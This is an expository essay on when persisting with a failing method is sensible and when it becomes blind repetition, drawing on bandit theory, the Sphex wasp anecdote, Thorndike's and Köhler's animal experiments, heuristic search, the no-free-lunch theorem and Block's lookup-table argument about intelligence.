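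The answer depends heavily on what the agent believed at the start. If it had considered every success chance from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, the chance that the next try succeeds after *k* failures would be 1/(*k* + 2). That falls to the rival's 10 percent only after eight failures. Two people who start with different beliefs can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to stop after the same run of failures.

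### Bandits and the value of finding out

An attempt can also be worth making for what the agent learns from it. Mathematicians study this in *bandit problems*, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler at a row of these machines doesn't know how well each one pays and has to decide which to play next.

In the example above, the first success ended the task, so learning that the method was sound came too late to be useful. Suppose instead that the tries go on indefinitely, each success scores one point, and a point on the next try is worth 0.9 of a point now. The rival is then worth 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1 point in total, and a method known to be sound is worth 3.

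One success proves the method sound, earns 1 point at once, and leaves the agent with prospects worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, for a total of 3.7. After a failure, the agent can switch to the rival one try late, which is worth 0.9. If the chance of success is *h*, another try is therefore worthwhile when 3.7*h* + 0.9(1 − *h*) is more than 1, so *h* must be above 1/28, or about 3.6 percent. This chance is 4.3 percent after five failures and 3.2 percent after six, so the agent should now switch after six failures instead of two. It should make the sixth try even though the rival is more than twice as likely to succeed on that try.

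The general solution uses the *Gittins index*, named after the statistician John Gittins. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains it as a way to compare each uncertain option with a certain one. If the agent could leave an uncertain option at any time for a guaranteed payoff, the option's index would be the payoff that makes leaving now and trying at least once more equally good. This payoff is easiest to express here as a steady amount per try, so the rival's index is 10 percent of a point.

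| Failures so far | Chance that the method is sound | Chance that the next try succeeds | Gittins index if successes keep paying (points per try) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 15.0% | 0.236 |
| 1 | 41.2% | 12.4% | 0.216 |
| 2 | 32.9% | 9.9% | 0.193 |
| 3 | 25.5% | 7.7% | 0.168 |
| 4 | 19.4% | 5.8% | 0.141 |
| 5 | 14.4% | 4.3% | 0.115 |
| 6 | 10.5% | 3.2% | 0.091 |

Gittins proved that always choosing the option with the highest index is the best possible policy if the options are independent and only the chosen one changes. Each option's index depends only on that option's history, so an agent with ten methods can do ten small calculations instead of planning through every possible order of trying them.

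Looking only one step ahead can give the wrong answer even in small problems. Scully and Terenin describe an agent that has opened a box containing a prize of 10 and can pay 1 to open each of two others before keeping a single prize. One has a one-in-two chance of holding 14, the other has a one-in-five chance of holding 18, and each is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one more box, the one that may hold 14 would be better, with an average gain of 1 compared with 0.6. But because the agent can open the remaining box if the first disappoints, it should start with the one that may hold 18, for an average of 11.4 compared with 11.3. The indices give this order directly, at 13 for the box that may hold 18 and 12 for the other.

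For tasks that end with the first success, Scully and Terenin give a version of the index based on time. For each possible deadline, the agent divides the expected time spent by the chance of finishing before the deadline, then takes the lowest ratio. After two failures, the uncertain method needs 10.1 tries per success at best, so the rival's 10 is slightly better. The same calculation shows that a try can be sensible even when it has no chance of immediate success. If a stone always cracks at the fifth hammer blow, the first four are certain to fail, but the hammer needs five blows per success, which beats the rival's 10. Because each blow changes the stone, striking it again isn't blind repetition.

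The proof no longer holds when the options are related. Ten failures with one method may mean that the method is bad, but they may also mean that the problem has no solution, so they make the other method less likely to succeed too. Scully and Terenin report that policies based on the index often still perform well in such cases but are not guaranteed to be the best.

### The wasp and the cricket

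The best-known example of blind repetition in an animal is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to look around, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to look again. According to the usual account, one wasp did this forty times without pulling the cricket straight in.

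The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in a 1963 book about the brain. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted him in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett used the story for about thirty years, notably to describe the fear that humans might be sphexish too, in less obvious ways.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the experiments had never given such a clear result. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who first reported the test in 1879, did move one wasp's cricket forty times. But he also tested wasps of the same species in another colony. After two or three repeats, the first wasp he tested there took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight into her burrow, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. Fabre believed that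 God had fixed the instincts of each species, and he treated these wasps as exceptions.

The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test over several days with a related species. Their wasp went back inside the first four times they moved her grasshopper, then pulled it in without checking the nest first. On the last day, she did this only after seven moves. Wooldridge's probable source, a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's forty repeats. Wooldridge omitted that result, as well as Fabre's name, and the missing name made the story harder to check.

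Later studies also had mixed results. In the 1930s and 1940s Gerard Baerends found that one caterpillar-hunting species repeated the visit up to twenty times before changing its behaviour. Walter Teschner reported in 1959 that a related species changed after only three or four. He also noticed that some wasps go inside to turn round, so the seemingly superfluous visit is necessary for pulling in their prey. One of Teschner's wasps dug her burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar kept sliding away before she could grab it. After six failures she gripped it in the middle instead of at the front, held it above the opening with her legs while she turned, and got it in.

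Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She worked with 31 wasps and moved the prey to fifteen positions around the entrance, between two and eight centimetres away, in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann listed six natural causes that can make prey disappear from the entrance. She thought the repeated visits were almost certainly adaptive, because prey pulled in backwards can easily get stuck.

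Keijzer is right that the usual story is misleading, but Brockmann's numbers don't support the opposite story either. Twelve of her wasps repeated the visit to the end, more than broke the pattern, and nobody knows how long they would have gone on. By the definition above, the first few repeats are sensible, because in nature prey that has slid away once will probably stay put the next time, and looking inside again takes little effort. In the experiment, however, the experimenter makes the result the same every time. At some point before the fortieth removal, the wasp has had ample evidence that the result won't change, and a wasp that still goes inside is repeating blindly. Whether an individual wasp uses the evidence seems to vary with species, colony and day.

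### Sorting cards by a rule that has changed

Psychologists call blind repetition in people *perseveration*, and a common way to measure it is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. *The Prominent Deck B Phenomenon in Schizophrenia* describes a computerised version. The person taking the test sees four cards and matches up to 128 further cards to them by the shape, colour or number of the figures on them. Nobody tells the person which rule applies, but after each card the computer reports whether the match was correct. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The test ends after six completed rules or when the cards run out.

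A *perseverative error* is a wrong match that would have been correct under the previous rule. *Shared cognitive mechanisms of hypnotizability with executive functioning and information salience* summarises studies of patients with brain damage, most of whom learn the first rule. Those with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, often have trouble abandoning that rule when it changes and keep matching by colour, for example, even though they are told each time that they are wrong.

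This is closer to blind repetition than most of what the wasps did, because the feedback is explicit and always true. But the error count is an imperfect measure of blind repetition. The first error after a change of rule can be perseverative by this definition, even though it was the most reasonable choice after ten successes. A cautious person might also suspect a slip and test the old rule once more. Only a longer run of such errors shows that somebody is not using the feedback. *Differential prefrontal-like deficit in children after cerebellar astrocytoma and medulloblastoma tumor* also points out that the test cannot distinguish damage to the frontal lobes from damage to the pathways that connect them to other regions.

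### Sensing that an approach has stopped paying

A person working on a hard problem rarely has known probabilities to put into Bayes' rule. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, proposes that tedium and frustration serve some of the same purpose. Each step takes some effort and brings some progress, and the ratio of progress to effort is the return on that step. Tedium results from long stretches of routine work that bring little progress, and frustration from repeated attempts that bring less progress than expected. Both are signs that the return has been low for a while.

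According to Aenugu, a solver getting a low return should look for a new way of representing the problem only when finding one and solving the problem with it is expected to take less effort than going on as before. If the old approach would take another 40 hours, and a new one would take 15 hours to find and 10 to use, the change saves 15 hours. It can save much more if the new approach also works on other problems. In 1614, John Napier complained that long multiplications and divisions were tedious and presented logarithms as the remedy, because they replace these operations with additions and subtractions. Aenugu illustrates the theory with historical examples but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that boredom causes people to rethink a problem.

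Experiments suggest that people are not very good at noticing when progress has stopped. Macchione and Coldren (2026), in *Individual Differences in Learning and Cessation Predict Academic Performance*, gave 183 American undergraduates three problems. In each, the student saw pairs of abstract figures that differed in four ways, chose one figure from each pair, and learned whether the choice was correct. The student had to work out which feature was always rewarded, and could quit at any point or make up to 64 choices per problem. The third problem had no solution, because the computer rewarded half of the choices whatever the student did.

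Macchione and Coldren considered learning to have ended once a student's error rate stopped changing by more than a set amount from one trial to the next. On the unsolvable problem, the median student reached that point after 9 trials and then went on for 47 more. Most students never quit. Their behavior did not fit an existing theory that people keep studying while they feel they are learning quickly and stop when progress levels off.

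An ideal reasoner would have stopped much sooner. If each of the four differences has two forms, such as large and small, then any of eight features could be the rewarded one. Each random result rules out half of them, so the expected number that still fit after nine trials is 8/2⁹, or less than 0.02. But reasoning this way takes perfect memory, and the students also had good reason to expect a solution. Both earlier problems had one, and rewards on half of the trials may have felt like partial success.

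On the unsolvable problem, students who continued longer after their errors levelled off tended to have higher scores on the ACT, a college admissions test, although all the measures of learning and stopping together explained only 13 percent of the variation in those scores. On the solvable problem, however, students who stopped promptly had higher scores. People can stop too early as well as too late. Macchione and Coldren cite experiments in which students stopped studying a text too early and remembered less of it.

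People may persist too long partly because they give too much weight to progress they have already made. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) tested this in *Building momentum* with a game in which players collected three kinds of tokens. Players earned points only for completing a set of seven tokens of one kind, and each round they chose which kind to try for. In one version, the most available kind came up 80 percent of the time when a player tried for it, and the other two 20 percent. After 30 rounds, a different kind became the most available.

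Suppose a player needs seven tokens of one kind to complete a set, and has six of a kind that has just become scarce and none of a kind that has become plentiful. The last scarce token takes 1/0.2 = 5 rounds on average, and a whole new set takes 7/0.8 = 8.75, so finishing the old set is quicker. If the player has only five scarce tokens, the last two take 10 rounds on average, so the player should start the new set. Aenugu and O'Doherty compared their players with a simulated agent that always pursued the set it expected to finish soonest. When one set had the most progress but another set's tokens were more plentiful, the players favoured the set with the most progress more often than the agent did. Players kept their tokens when they switched, so they had no reason to fear losing progress. Aenugu and O'Doherty attribute the bias to *momentum*, meaning that progress adds to the value a person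 places on a goal, and the added value lasts after the progress has slowed.

People may also fail to notice that they are stuck. *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* cites growing evidence that people report fewer impasses than their behaviour indicates. According to *The irreconcilability of insight*, one common cause of an impasse is *mental set*, the tendency to try methods that worked on similar-looking problems. Past success makes a method look promising, so it takes more failures to discredit it, much as a more favourable starting belief delayed the switch in the calculation above.

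*Unveiling the Aha! moment* simulates an agent in this position. The agent chooses cards and is confident at first in the obvious rules. The results contradict those rules, and around the seventeenth trial the agent becomes very uncertain about which cards to pick. It stays uncertain for about ten trials, until a success lets it simplify its picture of the task and find the right rule.

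## How trial and adjustment uses failure

A failed attempt can lead an agent to drop a method, but it can also improve the next attempt if the agent has some record of what it tried, a signal of how the attempt went, and a rule for changing course. The card sorters with prefrontal damage got a clear signal after every card and still sorted by the old rule, so a signal alone is not enough.

### A lock with four dials

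A lock with four dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has 10,000 possible codes. Suppose a thief wants to open it and every code is equally likely to be correct. If she keeps entering the same wrong code, the lock never opens. If she enters a random code each time and doesn't remember which codes have failed, every try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, so she needs 10,000 tries on average. No number of tries guarantees success. The chance that the lock is still closed is 37 percent after 10,000 tries and about 5 percent after 30,000.

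If someone tries the codes on a four-digit lock without repeating any, and each code is equally likely to be right, she needs 5,000.5 tries on average and 10,000 at most, whatever order she uses. She doesn't have to remember much, because if she counts up from 0000 the dials show how far she has got. But each failure rules out only one code, so remembering failures can at best roughly halve the average of 10,000 tries she would need if she guessed at random and allowed repeats.

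Now suppose the lock is worn, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct digit. The thief turns the first dial until it clicks, leaves it there, and moves to the second. If every digit she sets counts as a try, she needs at most 10 tries per dial, for a total of at most 40 and an average of 22. She now learns much more from a failure, since one silent digit on the first dial rules out a thousand codes.

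| | The lock only opens or stays shut | Each correct dial clicks |
|---|---|---|
| She forgets what has failed | 10,000 tries on average, no maximum | 40 on average, no maximum |
| She never repeats a failure | 5,000.5 on average, 10,000 at most | 22 on average, 40 at most |

The click reduces the average number of tries by a factor of 250 in the top row and about 227 in the bottom row, while remembering failures roughly halves it in either column. But the click helps only if something preserves its result. The thief in the top right cell forgets which digits she has tried, but she leaves a dial alone once it has clicked. If she spun all four dials again on every try, her average would go back up to 10,000.

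The rule for what to try after a failure also matters. A thief who works on one dial at a time may need up to forty tries. If she can hear which dial clicked, she can instead set all four dials to 0, then all four to 1, and so on up to 8. Any dial that hasn't clicked by then must belong on 9, so she can open the lock by the tenth try. Her memory and the click are the same as before, so the better rule alone cuts the maximum from forty tries to ten.

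### Thorndike's cats

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike began shutting hungry cats in boxes to see how they got out. *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) describes boxes about 20 inches long, with doors that opened when the cat pulled a wire loop, turned a wooden button or pressed a lever. Thorndike left food in sight outside the box, timed each escape and repeatedly put the cat back.

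A young cat new to the boxes squeezed, bit and clawed at everything until some movement happened to open the door. Cat 12, in a box with a loop at the front, took 160 seconds to escape the first time, then 30, 90 and 60. Its first six escapes averaged 64 seconds, and the last six of its 24 averaged 7. Thorndike proposed that the pleasure of escaping "stamped in" the movement that led to it, while the useless movements gradually died out. On this account, the cat retains its past successes and failures only as changes in the strength of its impulses, and it acts on the strongest one.

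He also concluded that the cats did not reason. A cat that saw why the loop opened the door should have got out at once from then on, but the recorded times mostly fell gradually rather than suddenly. This pattern is not decisive. Thorndike allowed that a very simple act could produce a sudden drop without any reasoning, and part of a gradual fall came from cats aiming the same movement better. His stronger evidence comes from a box where a cat had to press a thumb latch and push the door. Cats 1 and 6 got out several times, then failed, and eventually stopped trying, which makes it hard to believe that they had ever understood the latch.

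### Köhler's chimpanzees

In *The Mentality of Apes* (1925), the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler objected that Thorndike's boxes had given the cats little to understand. From inside, a cat could often see only the end of a string and not the bolt that the string moved. In his own experiments on Tenerife, mostly in the first half of 1914, Köhler gave chimpanzees problems and kept everything they needed in view as far as possible.

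One chimpanzee, Sultan, wanted fruit that lay outside the bars. He had two hollow bamboo rods, one thin enough to fit inside the other, but neither was long enough to reach the fruit. He failed for over an hour. He tried each rod, dragged over a box that didn't help, and used one rod to push the other along the ground until it touched the fruit, but he couldn't pull the fruit in. Köhler put a finger into the end of one rod as a hint, but it had no effect, and he stopped the experiment.

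The keeper stayed to watch and reported that Sultan sat playing with the rods, happened to hold them in a straight line, pushed the thin one into the thick one, and ran to the bars to fetch a banana. All this happened within five minutes. When the rods came apart, Sultan joined them again. The next day he spent only a few seconds on his old method before joining them, and later he made a rod out of three pieces.

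Köhler recognised insight when an animal, often after a pause, carried out a complete solution in one smooth movement and the solution suited the whole layout of the problem. He accepted that an accident had probably helped the chimpanzee Sultan, but thought it more important that Sultan could use the accident straight away. Thorndike's cat 12, by contrast, needed a dozen more escapes after its first lucky one before it could reliably get out within about 15 seconds.

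Insight solved only part of the problem for Köhler's chimpanzees. Several of them saw that putting a second box on the first would bring them closer to fruit hanging from the roof, but they had almost no idea how to make the pile stand. Köhler admits that they managed it by chance, after much muddling. Their solutions could also become habits. After about four weeks of box experiments, Sultan dragged boxes to the bars and began to build, although the fruit was lying on the ground outside.

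Failure could also mislead Sultan. The first time he put one box on another, the fruit was still too high to reach. Köhler moved it to a lower spot two metres away, but for a long time Sultan paid no attention to the boxes. His method was right and had failed because of the fruit's height, but he could observe only that the attempt had failed. When an attempt has many parts, its result doesn't show which part deserves the credit or the blame. Computer scientists call this the *credit assignment problem*. The worn lock avoids it because each dial has its own click.

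Thorndike's and Köhler's results conflict less than their conclusions do. Thorndike had excluded primates from his claims about animals, and his cats could see less of what they were working with than Köhler's chimpanzees could. Nobody knew what the chimpanzees had already learned. They lived wild until they were captured as juveniles, according to the University of Auckland's *Life stories of famous problem-solving chimps revealed* (2026), and Köhler says that they were constantly poking straws and small sticks into holes. Sultan's sudden solution may therefore have depended on years of small trials that nobody recorded. That would explain how he came to fit the rods together, but it explains less well why he ran to the bars at once, unless he also understood what a longer stick was good for.

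### Blind variation and selective retention

Accidents like Sultan's are central to a theory that the American psychologist Donald Campbell published in 1960. He called it *blind variation and selective retention*. An agent produces variations without knowing which will work, tests them, and keeps the ones that do. *Without Miracles* quotes Campbell's claim that this process is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge".

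Simonton (2022) points out in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell never required the variations to be random. A thief who tries codes in order from 0000 is systematic, but she is still blind in Campbell's sense because she has no reason to think 0417 is more likely to work than 0416. Campbell later tried the word "unjustified" instead, but it never caught on. His "blind" also differs from the "blind" in "blind repetition", because a blind variation is a new attempt that the agent has no particular reason to expect to succeed.

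The process as a whole is not blind, because the test picks out what works. However the thief chooses her digits, the click identifies the right ones. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Blind Variation and Selective Retention* adds that the word "and" implies a further principle, asymmetric transitions, which requires that a variation be able to settle into a stable state. The thief applies this principle when she leaves a dial where it clicked.

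People usually have some idea of what will work before they try it, and so did Sultan. When Köhler once gave him a tube with both ends blocked, Sultan looked at the ends and put it down without trying to join it to the other tube. *The Principle of Blind Variation* attributes such expectations to earlier trial and error, kept in memory. That may be true, but it is a postulate, and nobody can trace every hunch back to the trials behind it.

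Simonton treats blindness as a matter of degree. He gives each idea three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability *p* that it comes to mind straight away, its eventual usefulness *u*, and the person's advance knowledge *v* of that usefulness. The idea's "sightedness" is *puv*, and its creativity is (1 − *p*)*u*(1 − *v*), so a creative idea is useful but neither obvious nor foreseeable. In his example, *p* is 0.1, *u* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.5, which gives a creativity of 0.41 and a sightedness of 0.045.

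Simonton's definitions imply that a highly creative idea must be almost blind. He counts this in the theory's favour, but it comes from the definitions and not from any observation of people thinking. *Without Miracles* discusses a similar worry, that some of Campbell's own wording can sound true by definition. The formula also scores every useless idea 0 for sightedness, which oddly makes the thief's first wrong guess exactly as blind as her hundredth entry of a code she knows is wrong.

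Gabora (2013) rejects the theory for a different reason, arguing that each sketch Picasso made for *Guernica* changed the criteria by which he judged the next, so he never judged them all by the same criteria. This objection is serious when the goal changes during the work, but much weaker for a lock or a cube, where the goal stays the same.

### Newell and Simon's heuristic search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, were more interested in how a solver decides what to try. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), they described a problem as a space of states, with a starting state, a goal, and *operators*, the permitted moves from one state to another. Solving the problem means finding a path to the goal. Most spaces are far too large to explore completely, so the solver relies on heuristics. In a lecture published in 1976, they proposed that any system that works with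 symbols uses this kind of search to solve problems intelligently.

Newell and Simon's best-known heuristic is *means-ends analysis*. The solver compares the present state with the goal, picks out the most important difference, and looks for an operator that reduces it. If something prevents the solver from using that operator, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal, and the solver applies the same procedure to it. The General Problem Solver, a program they wrote with Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s, worked this way, using a table that listed which operators reduce which differences.

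A classic example is the Tower of Hanoi. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann describe a three-disc version in *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*. The discs, all of different sizes, start on the leftmost of three pegs. The solver must move them to the rightmost peg one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

The most important difference is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. It can't move with two discs on top of it, so the subgoal is to move those two to the middle peg. The small disc is on top of the medium one, so it goes to the right peg first. Then the medium disc goes to the middle, the small one goes on top of it, and the largest goes to the right. Moving the other two over by the same reasoning takes three more moves, for a total of seven.

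A cat in a puzzle box has to make a movement to learn that it fails. A solver using means-ends analysis can work out that a move is impossible without trying it, then make removing the obstacle its next subgoal.

Hambrick and his co-authors call problem-solving ability the essence of intelligence. Some of their evidence comes from tests in which people change the inputs of an unfamiliar system, watch the outputs, and work out how to steer it. In an analysis of 47 studies, scores on these tests correlated moderately with measures of intelligence (0.43), so the two could still be different abilities. They also argue that all thinking can count as problem solving, even reading the word "red" printed in green ink, which would make their conclusion partly a matter of definition.

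### Getting stuck

A solver of the Tower of Hanoi could try a simpler rule and refuse any move that lowers the number of discs on the right peg. It would never finish, because at least one disc has to move to the right peg and leave it again before the largest can get there. Improving a score step by step is called *hill climbing*, and this solver is caught in a *local trap*, where it can't reach the goal without first lowering its score.

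The Rubik's cube has many positions where a solver that accepts only improvements gets stuck. For example, turning a solved cube R U R' D R U' R' D' leaves 17 of the 20 movable pieces correct and cycles the other three, which are corners. If the score is the number of correct pieces, the cube looks nearly solved. But any quarter turn displaces four correct edges and at least one correct corner, and it can put at most three corners in place. None of the 12 possible quarter turns can therefore leave more than 15 correct pieces, so the solver never leaves this position.

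The eight turns D R U R' D' R U' R' solve this cube. After each turn, the number of correct pieces is 12, 7, 2, 5, 12, 7, 12 and finally 20. To place the last three corners, the solver has to disturb almost all the other pieces.

A solver can escape the trap by using a better score. The true distance to the solved cube has no traps, because from every unsolved position at least one turn reduces it by one. Korf's tables and the neural networks approximate this distance, and a search compensates for their errors. The solver can also treat the eight turns as a single move, so that the count goes straight from 17 to 20. The memorised sequences of the layer method work this way.

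A solver can also accept a worse position now and then. *Simulated annealing*, which Scott Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 1983, accepts a step that lowers the score by *d* with probability e^(−*d*/*T*). The temperature *T* starts high and gradually falls, so the solver accepts losses less often as the search goes on. With *T* at 5, it accepts a loss of five pieces 37 percent of the time, and with *T* at 1 only 0.7 percent. This works well when the solver only has to get through small losses. But on the cube above, each of the first three turns loses five pieces. Even with *T* at 5, a solver that proposes turns at random has only about a one in 35,000 chance of making those three turns in a row.

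### The no-free-lunch theorem

Each of these remedies suits some problems better than others. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method is better than another when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

Let *X* be a finite set of candidate solutions and *Y* a finite set of scores. A problem is a function *f* that gives every candidate a score, so if *X* has *n* members and *Y* has *k*, there are *k*ⁿ possible problems. A search method chooses a candidate, sees its score, and chooses the next in the light of everything it has seen so far. It never returns to a candidate that it has already tried. For any two such methods *a* and *b*, any number of tries *m*, and any sequence of scores *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ, the theorem states that

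Σ P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where each sum runs over all possible problems *f*. If every problem has equal weight, the two methods therefore have the same average performance, on any measure that depends only on the scores they find.

Three boxes, A, B and C, may each hold a coin, which gives eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens A and then B. Another opens A, then B if A was empty or C if A held a coin. Both find at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements, as does anyone else who opens two different boxes. A searcher who opens A twice finds a coin in only four.

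The theorem compares only searches that never revisit a point. Among these, no order of trying new candidates is better than another when all possible problems count equally. In that case the score of one candidate carries no information about the score of any other, so feedback is useless. The clicks help the thief because every code with the right first digit produces the same click from the first dial. If somebody had assigned clicks to the 10,000 codes at random, she could do no better than go down her list. But the theorem does not imply that blind repetition is as good as search, or that a thief who forgets which codes she has tried does as well as one who works through a list.

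If all conceivable problems are weighted equally, no agent that avoids repeats has an advantage over another that does the same. Under the goal-based definition, one agent can therefore be called better than another at finding strategies only for a given range of problems, or at least a given weighting of them.

Some agents can still be more intelligent than others in practice, because almost all the problems in the sum are patternless tables of scores, very unlike the problems that cats, chimpanzees and people face. With 10,000 candidates and only two possible scores, there are 2^10,000 problems, or about 10^3,010. Fewer than one in 500 of them has a description at least ten bits shorter than its full table of 10,000 bits. Real problems have regularities. A latch that opened the door yesterday will usually open it today, and a longer stick reaches further. An agent whose rules fit such regularities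 will do better than one whose rules don't, whether it worked the rules out for itself or somebody else supplied them.

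## Following a method and finding one

Suppose four solvers can each solve any scrambled cube in about a hundred turns. Clara memorised the layer method from the booklet that came with her cube. David worked out a similar method on his own over several weeks. A scripted program follows the layer method that a programmer typed in. A trained program started with only the list of possible turns and learned a method on a simulated cube, as Korf's program did in 1985.

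All four are equally intelligent at solving the cube if an agent only has to have a good strategy, but only David and the trained program qualify if it has to find the strategy itself. Nobody could identify those two from the solved cubes.

### How people learn the cube

Daniels, Moreau and Macnamara (2022), in *Learning and Transfer in Problem Solving Progressions*, cite an estimate that only 6 percent of the world's population has ever solved a Rubik's cube. They gave 133 people who had not solved one in the past three years four minutes with each of three practice cubes, without teaching them a method. Some practised on cubes of increasing size, some on the same sizes in another order, and some only on 5×5×5 cubes. Everybody then had four minutes with a 5×5×5 cube.

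For each colour, the researchers found the face that showed it most often and counted the stickers of that colour on that face. A person's score was the total for all the colours as a share of all the stickers. All three groups averaged 31 to 32 percent, while stickers scattered at random would score a little over 25 percent. People who did better on a test of abstract reasoning scored slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.24. Four minutes is far too short to invent a method, so these scores reflect people's first fumbling attempts rather than the kind of work David did.

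Being taught a method doesn't make the cube easy either. Meinz, Hambrick and colleagues (2023), in *Ability and Nonability Predictors of Real-World Skill Acquisition*, taught 79 American students a seven-step version of the layer method. For each step, the students watched a video, took a quiz, practised for as long as they liked and then tried the step on six test cubes. They got through 2.58 steps on average in sessions of up to six hours. Only one seems to have completed the course, since 35 ran out of time, 39 failed all six test cubes for some step, and four withdrew.

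Meinz and colleagues measured *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with tests of mental rotation, paper folding and pattern completion. It accounted for 30 to 35 percent of the variation in how well the students did. Working memory, personality and perseverance explained no significant further variation. *The Consequences of Cognitive Ability for Acquisition of a Real-World Skill* (2019), a conference poster on the same experiment, reports no sign that ability mattered less as training went on, although one session can't show what years of practice would do.

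Clara's memorising was therefore an achievement, and a sign that she could probably learn other methods too. She may also have understood a good deal of what she memorised. Lawler (2013), in *Getting Intelligence Into the Minds of People*, assumes that most people will never invent their own solution and describes how he came to understand the booklet's. He couldn't reliably remember the sequence U R U' R' U' F' U F. Then he noticed that it has two halves of four turns each, and that the mirror-image sequence has the same halves in the opposite order. He went through the turns slowly until he could see why they worked. Somebody who has done this still follows a supplied method, but is somewhere between Clara and David.

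### Block's lookup table

The scripted program needs no such understanding. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), made an extreme version of it the basis of an argument against judging intelligence by behaviour. His target was the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. John McCarthy had mentioned a similar machine in passing in 1956, according to McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, but Block was the first to analyse it thoroughly. His argument has six steps:

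1. Suppose that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.
2. A person can type only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour, so there are only finitely many hour-long conversations in which one side always replies sensibly.
3. A large enough team could, in principle, write them all down.
4. A very simple machine could use the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the second line. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.
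5. This machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, so by the supposition it is intelligent.
6. But all it does is match strings, and it is no more intelligent than a toaster.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, and that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often describe his machine, nicknamed Blockhead, as a decisive objection to the test. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends such tests but calls the worry about memorised answers the best argument against them.

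The argument depends mostly on its sixth step, which Block supports with the example of Jones, a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so the grandmasters are playing each other. Once people know this, they no longer take his games as evidence of his intelligence.

### A table of best moves

A similar table for the cube would list every position and, beside each, a turn that brings the cube one step closer to solved. A machine that looked up the position before every turn would solve any scramble in at most 26 quarter turns. It would do as well as Korf's search and far better than Clara or David.

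Some critics object that Block's table is physically impossible. Block puts the number of conversations at roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰. McDermott allows the judge about 10³⁶⁷ different messages in each of 50 exchanges, which makes 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ entries (he gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which doesn't match his own figures). The observable universe has room for only about 10¹⁸⁵ objects of the smallest physically meaningful size. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because if intelligence simply *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, then an imaginary machine with that capacity must be intelligent too.

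This is a good answer to somebody offering a definition, but it doesn't show that behaviour is poor evidence, because nothing in the real world could converse well for an hour using such a table. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, defend Turing this way.

That defence fails for the cube. With 12 possible turns, each entry takes half a byte, so the whole table would take about 22 million terabytes, or roughly a million 20-terabyte disks. Treating rotations and mirror images of a position as the same would cut this to about 22,500 disks. Filling them would be slow and expensive but physically possible, so a solver with a perfect record on the cube could still be just looking up the answers.

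Another reply is that the intelligence lies in whoever built the table. Block agrees about his own table, since a member of the team thought of every pun in it, but he argues that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. The reply fits the scripted program, because whoever devised the layer method deserves the credit for it. It doesn't fit the cube table, because nobody would have to think of the entries. A short program could generate them by working outwards from the solved cube, much as Korf's did for the corners.

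McDermott uses the same idea against Block. If a program could model a person well enough to converse like one, an automatic procedure could convert its possible behaviour over an hour into a table. McDermott calls this table an optimised version of the program, and argues that anyone who considers the program intelligent should consider the table intelligent too.

But "optimised" hides a difference that matters for the goal-based definition. The program that fills the cube table tries turns and records where they lead, while the machine that uses the finished table only reads the record. If intelligence means finding strategies, filling the table involves intelligence but looking up a move does not. Block also denies that the lookup is intelligent, but his reason is that looking things up is too simple a process. He would say the same of a table that had come together by cosmic accident.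 He admits that he can't say how rich a process has to be to count as intelligent.

A behaviourist can also reject the sixth step and call the table intelligent. The philosopher Michael Dummett held that a robot that behaved in all the essential ways like a speaker of a language would deserve as much credit for knowing it as a human speaker, whatever its mechanism. This view is attractive partly because it avoids prejudice. If Martians wrote books and traded with people, it would be absurd to call them stupid because their brains worked differently. Block agrees about the Martians, since he rules out only one kind of process.

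Calling the table intelligent does no harm if somebody just wants solved cubes, but it blurs the difference between having a strategy and finding one. That difference would affect behaviour if the goal changed. Suppose the solver now has to produce a checkerboard pattern on every face. The table has no entries for this goal. David could still use the table by relabelling the pieces so that the checkerboard counts as solved, but he would have to think of that himself.

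### Skill and the acquisition of skill

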